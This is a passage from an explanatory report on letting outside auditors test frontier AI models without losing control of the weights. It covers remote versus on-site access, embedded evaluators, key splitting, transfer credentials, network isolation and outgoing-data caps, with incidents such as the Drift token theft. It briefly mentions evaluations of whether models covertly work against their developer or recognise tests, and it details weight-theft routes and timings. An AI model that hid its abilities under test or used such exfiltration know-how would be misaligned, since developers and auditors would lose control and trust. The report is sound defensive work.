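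The paper concludes that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. Manipulation is dangerous because the altered model reaches everyone who uses it afterwards, but the risk is smaller in an audit that uses a scratch copy. The auditor can retrain the copy freely if the developer keeps it inside its own systems, blocks any route from it back to the live model and deletes it at the end. Theft is still possible, but no more likely than before.

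The matrix rates risk by the kind of access, not by where it takes place, so it can't settle whether a copy should move. Reading the weights is rated "High" for theft whether the auditor sees them on a monitored terminal or keeps them on its own disks. Against theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments and "no-export environments", from which users cannot take files away, and make the developer responsible for both. Location matters here because a developer can enforce these controls most easily on machines it runs.

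Meta approved the researchers who received LLaMA but had no control over their copies afterwards, and the model leaked. In June 2023, US Senators Blumenthal and Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had released the model without restricting access. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors as well as inadequate protection. Encryption in transit would not have prevented it, because each researcher was meant to receive a readable file.

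The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients, just as it grows with repeated attacks. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among a hundred recipients is 63%. A single auditor with SL3 security and a contract is a much safer recipient than a large group of researchers, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence that auditors leak.

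### Can access without a copy satisfy both?

For tests of the model itself it mostly can, with a complication about volume. Take a model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer at 2 bytes each (plausible figures for a very large model, but invented). Full activations come to

$$100 \times 16{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 3.2 \text{ MB per token}$$

After 625,000 tokens, about the length of several novels, the auditor would have received 2 TB of activations, as much data as the weights themselves. A limit on outgoing data loose enough to allow this would also let a thief take the model. Charnock and colleagues add that activations and gradients help an attacker reverse-engineer the model. So answers, log-probabilities and simple fine-tuning suit a remote interface, while work on internals should be done where the weights are stored. A probe that reduces each token's activations to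 one 4-byte score would send out only 2.5 MB for the same text.

It is less clear that access without a copy can satisfy the demand for independence. Most recent experience with such access comes from *embedded evaluators*, outside staff who work inside a developer and in principle have access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic started embedded evaluation in September with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised that evaluators would see models in training and talk directly with employees, and acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see. Anthropic is paying for the work for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and NPR notes that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.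 On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail that condition. METR, which joined in October, says it takes no money from AI companies.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on site. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

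- Apollo has six people there for four months, to check whether models could covertly work against the company.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests in its six-week pilot, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training.

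In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models. Goodfire's work may be one of the first cases, although ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the program falls short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons. The two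 sides must also negotiate what the assessors may publish. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These limits are serious, but sending the assessors 2 TB of weights would fix almost none of them. Von Arx wants conversations and messages. thezvi complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an auditor cannot learn from the weights.

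The trend in auditing also favours leaving the weights in place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who wanted 20 versions from the course of training would have to transfer 40 TB, and each version would be another model to protect. An auditor working on the developer's premises could open them there one at a time.

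Once the auditor has its own copy of the model, the developer can no longer end the test, see which questions the auditor asks, or secretly substitute a better-behaved model. None of the critics accuses OpenAI of doing these things, but an auditor who relies on the developer's machines may be unable to rule them out.

### The decision for the 2 TB model

The parties can decide in five steps:

1. Name the claim that the audit has to check and the operations that the check requires.
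2. If answers, log-probabilities or simple fine-tuning are enough, give the auditor remote access.
3. If the check needs internals or company records, or produces too much data to send out, bring the auditor's staff or code to the weights.
4. Ask what the auditor would still be unable to establish. Move a copy only if that gap could change the audit's conclusion and possession of the weights would close it.
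5. Confirm that the auditor and the cloud provider meet the level of protection for the transfer. If they don't, keep the weights in place and have the auditor report the gap.

Suppose the developer in the running example claims that its model gives no serious help with cyberattacks and doesn't hide abilities during tests. To check the first claim, the auditor needs a helpful-only version, which would call for SL4 protection if it left the developer's premises. But the auditor needs only the model's answers, so it can query the model remotely, though some answers will need careful handling. It can then fine-tune a scratch copy on the developer's servers to see whether more ability comes out. To check the second claim, the auditor's staff can run probes on the developer's premises and take away the scores. Nothing so far justifies a transfer, since neither convenience nor a general feeling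 that independent auditors ought to have their own copy is a good enough reason.

A specific reason to doubt the developer's machines would justify giving the auditor its own copy of the model. Suppose the auditor sends the same 1,000 prompts through the remote interface and through a terminal on the developer's premises. The log-probabilities differ by more than rounding on different chips can explain, and the developer can't account for the difference. Either one of the two is not the model under audit, or something is altering its output. The auditor's staff first try the easier remedy, which is to check the hash of the weights, watch the developer load them, and repeat the run. If the developer refuses, or the results still disagree, the auditor cannot trust any result from those machines. With its own copy, it can repeat every test on hardware that the developer doesn't run. After the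 model's release, it can also compare its copy with the public service, without notice, to check whether the developer gave it the real model.

A copy might also have to leave the developer if the test material, such as a government's questions about weapons, is too secret for the developer to see, unless a TEE can hide that material on the developer's own machines.

In the example, the second run also disagrees. The developer agrees to send the version with ordinary safeguards to machines the auditor rents, and keeps the helpful-only version in-house.

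## Separating approval, transfer and custody of the keys

Sending the 2 TB involves approving the transfer, running it, holding the key that decrypts the files, and keeping a record of the transfer. In a small company, one administrator might do all four. Anyone who stole that administrator's password could approve a transfer to themselves, send the files, decrypt them and delete the record.

The main design rule is to give approval, transfer and key custody to different people and systems, so that no single compromise releases a readable file. This is called separation of duties. For a transfer, it mostly means keeping the encrypted files and their key apart. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each one (an illustrative figure), the chance of getting both is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%, as long as the two are independent. Independence is easy to lose, for instance when one administrator can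 reset everybody's password.

### One request from start to finish

In the running example, the developer and the auditor could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who has it | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The auditor's project lead | Ask for a particular version of the model | Approve the request or start the transfer |
| Approvers | Two of the developer's staff, one from the model team and one from security | Sign or refuse the request | Move or decrypt the files |
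| Coordinator | A file transfer service | Order two stores to exchange approved files | Change the approval or decrypt the files |
| Key custodians | Three other members of the developer's staff | Release the key, if two of them agree | Reach the encrypted files |
| Record keeper | A separate logging service, with a copy at the auditor | Add and read entries | Alter entries, or approve, move or decrypt anything |

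The request then goes through seven steps, and each one adds an entry to the record.

1. The auditor's project lead sends the request over the control channel. It names the model version, the purpose, the receiving store and the date on which access should end.
2. An automated job inside the developer's network encrypts a copy of the weights and places it in an outgoing store. It also produces a manifest, a signed list of the files with a hash of each, and passes the key to the custodians.
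3. The two approvers compare the request with the audit agreement. Each signs an approval that contains the hash of the manifest, the address of the receiving store and an expiry time.
4. The coordinator receives the approval and a credential that lasts a few hours. The credential allows it to read one folder in the outgoing store and write to one folder in the receiving store.
5. The outgoing store checks the signatures, the expiry time and the destination for itself, then sends the encrypted files straight to the receiving store.
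6. The auditor's staff check the files against the manifest and sign a receipt.
7. Two custodians check the approval and the receipt. They release the key to the auditor's rented machines once those machines have proved what software they are running.

The check in step 5 stops a compromised coordinator from redirecting the files, because it can't forge the approvers' signatures on a new destination. The custodians also need an independent check, because two dishonest approvers could name a store that belongs to a thief, and custodians who only follow approvals would send the key there too. The custodians should compare the destination with a list that the approvers cannot edit, which the developer drew up when it signed the audit agreement.

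The automated job in step 2 is an exception to the rule because it handles both the readable weights and the key. It has to run where the developer already keeps its own copy of the weights, at the same level of protection. The separation ends at step 7. From then on, the auditor's machines have both the files and the key, and the developer depends on how well those machines are protected.

### Orders on one path, files on another

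Research institutions had to move very large files between computing centres before AI developers did. Globus' *GridFTP*, a short history of one widely used method, describes the software that coordinated these transfers. This software only had to give instructions and schedule jobs, and it usually had no fast network connection, so sending the data through it would have slowed the transfers down. The designers therefore chose a *third-party transfer*, in which a coordinator gives the sender and the receiver enough information to connect securely. The data then pass directly between the two, without going through the coordinator.

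GridFTP extends FTP, an old file-transfer protocol that uses separate connections for commands and data. According to GridCF, the community group that maintains the GridFTP software, it encrypts the command connection, called the control channel, by default. GridFTP can also split a file across several parallel connections, and it sends regular restart markers, so a 2 TB transfer that fails near the end doesn't have to start again.

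Globus, a service for moving research data, runs the coordinator in the cloud. *The Globus Research Data Management Platform* explains that its software checks users' permissions, sets up the connection and recovers from faults, while the data bypass the service. In an older installation guide, Globus assigns network port 2811 to the control channel and ports 50000 to 51000 to the data. Globus leaves the data ports open to any address in that guide, which is convenient for a university with many partners, but a developer sending weights should open them only to the auditor's store.

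An attacker who took over a coordinator of this kind could not read the files as they crossed the network. Globus' *FAQs* state that only the servers at the two ends can access the data channel, and that the service uses temporary credentials and never keeps a user's password. Users sign in through their own institution and Globus never receives those credentials, so a break-in would not yield a collection of permanent passwords.

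The attacker could still do considerable damage with the temporary credentials. In Globus's older documentation, "activation" means that a user delegates credentials to the service so that it can reach a store on the user's behalf. While such a credential is valid, an attacker who controls the coordinator could presumably order a different transfer, such as one to their own store. The attacker could also cancel transfers, overwrite files at the receiving end and see who is sending what to whom.

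A compromised coordinator might also weaken the connection's security. The GridFTP client has an option to turn off data channel authentication, and GridCF warns that the client can silently fall back from the "private" setting a user has requested. The two stores should therefore refuse any connection below a fixed security standard, whatever the coordinator requests.

The default settings are reasonable for open research data but too weak for model weights. Globus authenticates the data channel but does not encrypt it unless somebody turns encryption on. GridCF notes that the server normally runs the control and data channels in the same process, so a flaw in the part that handles commands could also expose the files. GridCF documents more secure arrangements. For the 2 TB of weights, the safest course is to encrypt the files before the transfer software touches them and send the key by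 another route, so that the files are unreadable in transit even if the data channel is unencrypted.

### Limiting each credential

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. RAND's list of controls for weights includes restricting access by role and letting only authorised users reach the network used to store and transfer the weights. In the example, the coordinator can read one folder and write to another, but it cannot delete files, look in other folders or create new credentials. The approvers' accounts have no access to storage.

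Cloud providers implement this with *roles*, sets of permissions that a named outsider can take up for a limited time. The auditor creates a role in its own cloud account that permits writing to the incoming folder, and names the coordinator as the only party that may use it. When the transfer starts, the coordinator requests the role from the cloud provider and receives a credential that expires after, say, an hour. The two organisations never exchange a permanent password, and the auditor can delete the role without anyone's help.

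Roles can fail through the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a trusted service into using its permissions for them. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to its own directory, which also held the billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

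A coordinator that serves many developers could be tricked in the same way. Each developer has created a role for the coordinator to use. A dishonest customer asks the coordinator to send its files but enters the name of another developer's role. Because the coordinator is authorized to use that role, the cloud provider grants the request, and the dishonest customer receives the other developer's model.

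To prevent this, the coordinator gives each customer a different identifier (Amazon's cloud calls it an external ID), and each developer's role accepts only requests that contain that developer's identifier. The coordinator fills in the identifier itself, based on who is asking, so the dishonest customer's request carries the wrong one and fails. This fault is less likely in Globus, because its applications act with permissions that a particular user has consented to delegate.

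Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, and make the developer responsible for all three. An audit on rented machines requires access to computing infrastructure, which they rate "High" for both stolen credentials and lingering access and describe as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

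Expiry is a weak defence against a thief who is ready to act, though. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying the whole model takes

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ bits per byte}}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 27 minutes. A credential that lasts an hour is long enough to steal the model twice, so what it opens matters more than when it expires.

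### The Drift tokens

In 2025, thieves obtained readable data from many companies by breaking into one intermediary and stealing the Drift chatbot's *OAuth tokens*. Salesforce, which stores customer data for other businesses, accepted these strings of characters in place of a password.

The security firm Mandiant traced the theft back several months, according to findings that Drift's owner, Salesloft, published in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from it, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens.

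*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief exported data from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the thief had also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts. *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (TechCentral.ie, 2025) reports that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

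Larsen and colleagues say the theft did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens worked as intended, and each customer's original consent covered everything the thief did with them. A transfer coordinator holds the same kind of credential. If that credential gives access only to encrypted files, a thief who repeats the Drift attack gets nothing readable.

Simply restricting Drift's tokens to Drift's own internet addresses might have helped. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. Of the 20 suspicious addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Customer accounts with this restriction would have rejected the Tor traffic, but an intruder working from inside Drift's systems could still have got through.

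The thief also tried to hide by deleting the query jobs, but the logs survived, and companies could use them to look for signs of theft. This is a good reason to have a separate record keeper. The thief searched the stolen records for further credentials. Those records included customer support cases, where people may paste a password to get a problem solved, so the developer and the auditor should never send keys, passwords or download links through the ticketing system that handles their requests.

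### Download links

A time-limited download link is one of the simplest ways to share a file from cloud storage. The owner signs a web address that specifies which files it opens, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. The storage service checks the signature but not who is using the link, so a thief who obtains it has the same access as the auditor.

Microsoft (2023) advises customers of Azure, its cloud service, to limit each link to the smallest necessary set of files and permissions and to have it expire within an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, the 2 TB would take almost four and a half hours, so the auditor's software would have to request new links during the transfer. This is a small nuisance, but it lets the developer check before each renewal that the approval is still in force.

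Microsoft published this advice after one of its own links had exposed private data for almost three years. Its AI researchers had posted the link on GitHub so that the public could download open-source image-recognition models. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the mistake, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private files. These included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

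The link also let anyone delete or overwrite files. The public models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them. Microsoft's researchers had published the link in July 2020 with an expiry date of 5 October 2021, which they extended to 2051 on 6 October 2021. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft said no customer data had been exposed.

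Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the cause. Microsoft blames the employee's settings and says the link feature has no vulnerability. Wiz blames the feature too, because a user can create this type of link on their own computer without Azure recording it. Administrators then have no list of existing links. Unless a link was tied to a stored policy beforehand, they can cancel it only by changing the account key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key. Wiz sells tools for finding such problems, but its technical criticism is convincing. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

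Under the design rule, the researchers should not have been able to decide what to share, create the link and publish it without anyone else's approval. The developer in the example should use a separate storage account that holds only the encrypted files for this audit, as Wiz recommends for any external sharing. Only the service that checks approvals should be able to create links, and it should record each link when it creates it, because a download log won't include links that nobody has used yet.

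### Approval by two people

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes *dual authorisation*, the NIST control (AC-3(2)) that requires two people to approve a sensitive action. It applies mainly to operations on models that need SL5 protection and on the keys to those models. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian at the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. One reason they give is that private companies can't vet employees as thoroughly as governments can, so companies should not rely on any single employee.

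The draft allows companies to enforce the rule with approval software or with cryptography. Approval software is easier to use, but an administrator who can change it or sign in as someone else can bypass it. Two honest approvers will also approve a theft unknowingly if their screens show the auditor's store as the destination but the underlying order names another. Each approver should therefore check the destination and the hash on a separate device before signing.

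Cryptographic enforcement goes further by splitting the key, so that no one person has it and there is no setting to override. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979 that is better than cutting the key in half, which would tell each holder half of the key and make the files unreadable if either half were lost. His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point.

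Suppose the secret is 42. The developer picks a random slope, here 17, and calculates points on a line that starts at 42. The arithmetic is *modulo 97*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97:

$$f(x) = 42 + 17x \pmod{97}$$

$$f(1) = 59, \qquad f(2) = 76, \qquad f(3) = 93$$

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 each get one of these numbers, called a share. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to $x = 0$:

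- *Custodians 1 and 2:* the slope is $76 - 59 = 17$, and the secret is $59 - 17 = 42$.
- *Custodians 1 and 3:* the slope is $(93 - 59)/2 = 17$, and the secret is $59 - 17 = 42$.
- *Custodians 2 and 3:* the slope is $93 - 76 = 17$, and the secret is $76 - 2 \times 17 = 42$.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Custodian 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 59, modulo 97. The secret could be 42 with a slope of 17, or 90 with a slope of 66, because $90 + 66 = 156$, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so all the secrets are equally likely. Without the modulus, a share of 59 and a positive slope would show that the secret was below 59. The modulus is prime so that the division in the second calculation always has an answer.

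A number below 97 is easy to guess. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than $2^{256}$, but the method is the same. To require three people instead of two, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

A custodian can still disrupt recovery of the key by giving a false share. If custodian 1 gives 60 instead of 59, custodians 1 and 2 get 44, and the files won't open. They can't tell from their two shares which one is false, because any two points lie on a line. Custodian 3 can find out by combining shares with custodian 2. They get 42, which opens the files, so custodian 1's share was the false one.

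Key splitting also does not protect the key once the shares are combined. The machine that combines them briefly holds the whole key, so an attacker who compromises it can steal the key. The machine should therefore be protected hardware that no single custodian controls.

The security of a split key depends on who holds the shares as much as on the mathematics. If the developer, the auditor and the cloud provider each hold one share, the auditor and the provider can open the weights without the developer. A developer that wants a veto should give all three shares to its own staff, as in the example.

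### The costs of separation

Requiring more people makes the key safer but can make it harder to get. Suppose each custodian has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour and a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others (both figures are invented).

| Who must agree | Key available within an hour | Enough dishonest custodians to release it |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 90% | 1% |
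| Both of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three custodians is better than relying on a single custodian on both counts. It is about three times as vulnerable to collusion as requiring both of two, but that seems acceptable in exchange for far fewer delays. Delays matter because audits are short. A day spent waiting for a signature would have taken up a quarter of SecureBio's time with Astra. The simplest remedy is to finish the approvals before the audit period starts.

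The collusion figures are optimistic, since custodians are rarely independent. They may be friends, report to the same manager or fall for the same fraudulent email. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. With a split key, however, former custodians may have kept their shares. The developer can issue new shares of the same secret with a different slope, so that an old share will not combine correctly with a new one. But two old shares will still recover the key, so if two former custodians might cooperate, the developer has to re-encrypt the files with a new key.

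NIST also warns that dual authorisation can be dangerous when public safety depends on an immediate response. In a transfer of weights, the urgent action is nearly always to stop something. The developer can therefore let any one approver or custodian halt a transfer or block a key, and still require two people to release anything. A false alarm would delay the auditor, but that is less harmful than a mistaken release, which could make the developer lose control of its model.

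A model that serves customers is harder to handle because its machines may need the key again after a power failure at night. Two people can approve in advance the key's automatic release to particular machines. An emergency password that bypasses all the rules would bring back the single point of failure that the separation was meant to remove, although it would be simpler. If a company insists on having one, using it should alert several people at once, and the password should then stop working.

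The cloud provider can also undermine the separation, because providers commonly offer both storage and key management. Their storage services often decrypt a file automatically for anyone with the right permissions. Encryption of this kind protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against a stolen credential that covers both services or an intruder who controls the provider's systems. The provider may have separate teams run the two services, but the developer has to rely on the provider's assurance that it does.

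The developer in the example should encrypt the weights before they reach the provider and keep the key in its own hardware or with another company. The provider's storage then never holds a readable copy. But if the developer's key service is down when the auditor's machines restart, the audit stops. The key must also reach the provider's machines before the model can run, and only a trusted execution environment can hide it from the provider there.

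## Isolating the networks and limiting outgoing traffic

Dividing approval, transfer and key custody protects the weights from one dishonest person or one stolen password. It does little against an intruder who already controls a machine that holds readable weights, because that intruder can open a connection and send them without anyone's approval. To stop this, the developer and the auditor have to restrict which networks their machines can reach and how much data they can send.

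### From a private link to no link

The table starts with the weakest form of isolation. Developers usually combine several of them.

| Isolation | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private link between cloud accounts | Attempts by strangers on the public internet to reach the store | Anyone with valid credentials on either side; the provider's own staff | Hours within one provider, often weeks for a new line from the developer's building |
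| List of permitted destinations | Connections to every other address | Anything sent to an address on the list | Constant upkeep |
| Dedicated transfer zone | Direct contact between outsiders and machines with readable weights | Whatever the approved process releases, rightly or wrongly | Extra storage, extra copying and staff to run it |
| One-way hardware link | All traffic in the opposite direction on that link | Harmful content travelling in the permitted direction | Special equipment, and no automatic request for missing data |
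| No outside connection (an *air gap*) | Attacks that need a network route | People, drives and stray signals from the equipment | Staff carry every update, data set and result in or out |

A private link is a route that the cloud provider runs between two customers' accounts without using the public internet. It can join two whole networks or open a single store to the other side. Opening a single store is safer because it exposes less. The provider does not necessarily encrypt traffic on a private link. NIST's guidance on network boundaries, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in the draft SL5 standard, warns that commercial telecommunications services run on equipment shared between customers and may add risk whatever the contract terms. In the running example, the weights start in the developer's own data centre, so the developer would also have to lease a line from there to the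 provider.

An allowlist blocks all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations. Keeping the list short is hard because machine-learning software routinely contacts outside servers for packages, updates and licence checks. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends an empty list, or one that contains only an internal copy of the software the team needs, along with an automatic check that rejects any new component requiring another destination. Without such a check, isolation weakens as programmers add components. This is one practitioner's advice, but exceptions usually do build up this way.

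The entries also have to be precise, because listing a cloud provider's entire storage service permits uploads to any customer's storage on that service, including a thief's. The developer's list should name only the auditor's store. It should cover name lookups as well as file transfers, since NIST includes that background traffic in what an organisation has to control.

A transfer zone is a small network with its own staging area, placed between the developer's internal systems and the outside. The SL5 draft requires something similar for data coming in, which must wait in a physically separate area until it has passed screening. For the 2 TB of weights, the developer and the auditor would each have a zone:

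1. The developer's encryption job writes the encrypted files into the outgoing zone, and the zone then closes its inner connection.
2. The outgoing zone opens its outer connection and sends the files to the auditor's incoming zone.
3. The incoming zone closes its outer connection before it passes the files to the test machines.

There is never an open path from the internet to the readable weights. An intruder who gets into either zone finds only encrypted files. However, the 2 TB has to be copied three times, which takes about 80 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, rather than 27 for a single copy.

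A one-way hardware link, or *data diode*, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no physical means of sending anything back. A one-way rule in firewall software is weaker, because an intruder who takes over the firewall can change the rule. Ordinary transfer software doesn't work over a diode, because it waits for the receiver to confirm each piece. The sender instead adds extra data that the receiver can use to rebuild lost pieces. With 20% extra, the 2 TB would take 32 minutes to send. If too much was lost to rebuild, the auditor's staff would have to request the missing data over the control channel.

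A diode pointing towards the auditor's machines lets the weights in and nothing out, but an audit has to produce results, so those machines need a separate, tightly limited way out. The SL5 data centres that RAND proposed in August combine diodes with strict internal partitions and formally verified rules for crossing between them, meaning rules mathematically proved to work as specified. RAND considers the technology ready to use today but recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use.

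Even an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, is not completely secure. Nevo's list of ways to attack an AI developer includes gaining digital access to air-gapped networks and exploiting signals that leak from equipment. The SL5 draft therefore adds radio shielding, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless devices. An air gap also does not stop an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive.

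Nobody outside the leading developers knows how much an air gap would slow their work, but Anthropic has begun to find out. *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's safety plans, describes a very small simulation of the company's main work on isolated networks, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By its 19 October update, it had run workloads in prototype environments to test how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes gave physical security a lower priority, and the update contains no figure for lost productivity. The change of mind is still encouraging for audits, but the company announced no similar plan for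 training.

### The SL5 draft's network

Thiergart and colleagues combine most of these forms of isolation. The outer layer of their design is the *SL5 Network*, which is not connected to any outside network. It can cover several data centres and offices if each meets all the SL5 requirements. Researchers can write code and run experiments on it.

The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive weights and every system that needs direct access to them. All model training, fine-tuning, running and study of model internals takes place there. Each enclave must fit within one facility. A company can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network.

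An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and signed. The draft bans interactive coding there, so an auditor studying the model's internals would have to wait for the company to test and sign each new program. An auditor without the highest staff clearance would also need a constant escort. The design would protect the weights well during a white-box audit but make the audit much slower.

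The facilities on the SL5 Network still have to exchange data, and the draft requires at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, at every connection between them. The second encrypts the output of the first, and the equipment at the other end removes the layers in reverse order. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's hardware, firmware or key management still has to get through the other layer, whereas two encryptors from the same supplier might share the flaw. The draft takes this principle from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two".

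Each encryptor must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The drafters are not certain this is enough against a leading state. Governments and their contractors can obtain encryptors that meet a higher NSA standard, and the drafters suggest using those if the government cooperates.

Having more equipment also means more breakdowns. A *fail-closed* encryptor stops all traffic when it fails, which is safe but inconvenient. A link with two encryptors at each end depends on four of them. If each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others (an invented figure), the link works

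$$0.999^4 \approx 99.6\%$$

of the time, which means about a day and a half of interruptions a year. The draft leaves open how to provide backups.

Once traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the shielded area, it has to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly practical over continental distances.

The drafters doubt that anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several approved encryptors in series, but they list this as an open question and ask for evidence either way. The answer matters most to a developer that wants to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep combining their gradients to update the weights. For a model with one trillion parameters, a full set of gradients at 2 bytes each is another 2 TB. If each training step took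 ten seconds (again an invented figure), the sites would normally combine gradients 8,640 times a day, while a courier might allow one exchange a day.

According to the draft, training across sites may be infeasible under these rules, or may need very different methods. One speculative example it gives is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. This might work better than most alternatives because each site can spend a long time generating attempts before it needs an update. Sending a finished model to an auditor is much easier because it takes only one trip.

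### Limiting the rate of outgoing data

The SL5 draft also puts a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. A system that looks for suspicious traffic can miss an attack, but a capped line carries the same small amount of data whether anyone notices the attack or not. At 1 megabit per second, sending the 2 TB takes

$$\frac{8 \times 2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 1.6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

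or about 185 days. The developer can't assume that a thief would send all 2 TB, however. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed for theft, so a cap has to assume a smaller file. The last column of the table assumes one eighth of the size.

| Outgoing rate | Full 2 TB | One eighth (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
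| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 23 days |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5 years | 231 days |

One eighth is only an illustration, and a cautious developer would plan for a smaller file still. The difference is larger than it looks, because a cap works by giving the defenders time. Suppose they have a 2% chance of noticing the theft on any given day (an invented figure). The thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then

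$$0.98^{185} \approx 2\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.98^{23} \approx 63\%$$

A cap that looked nearly sufficient for the larger file fails more than half the time with the smaller one. Without monitoring, even the lowest cap only delays the loss. The SL5 draft therefore also calls for monitoring, with a running total of the data that has left.

The drafters leave the cap's value to each organisation, which should base it on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They say a cap is possible only if the weights are far larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. Text output easily meets this condition. At roughly 4 bytes per token, a line of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, far more than a team of auditors could read.

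By contrast, a popular public service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 people needs 160 megabits per second, enough to transfer the full 2 TB out in 28 hours. Images and video need far more bandwidth. This variation may be one reason why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Brown and colleagues credit a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt with the idea of limiting uploads from model servers to what customers need. Such a limit protects a server with a few users much better than one with millions.

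Some audit work also produces too much data for a capped connection. With the 3.2 MB of activations per token from the earlier example, a cap of 1 megabit per second would let out one token's activations every 26 seconds. The probe scores for the whole 625,000-token text would take 20 seconds. As a general approach, the SL5 draft recommends putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only summaries. It also suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. That would be a mistake in an audit, because auditors need the reasoning to see whether the model identified the task as a possible test, and text uses little of the allowance.

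The cap has to apply to the combined traffic over all outgoing routes, and every additional copy of the weights adds another route. If the developer's site and the auditor's machines each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to both could copy half the model from each and have all of it in 93 days.

A cap on outgoing bandwidth does not protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send, and a 1 MB evaluation log takes 8 seconds. Research methods are also difficult to contain because, according to RAND's study of algorithmic insights, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a developer can't gather them in one guarded place as it can with weights.

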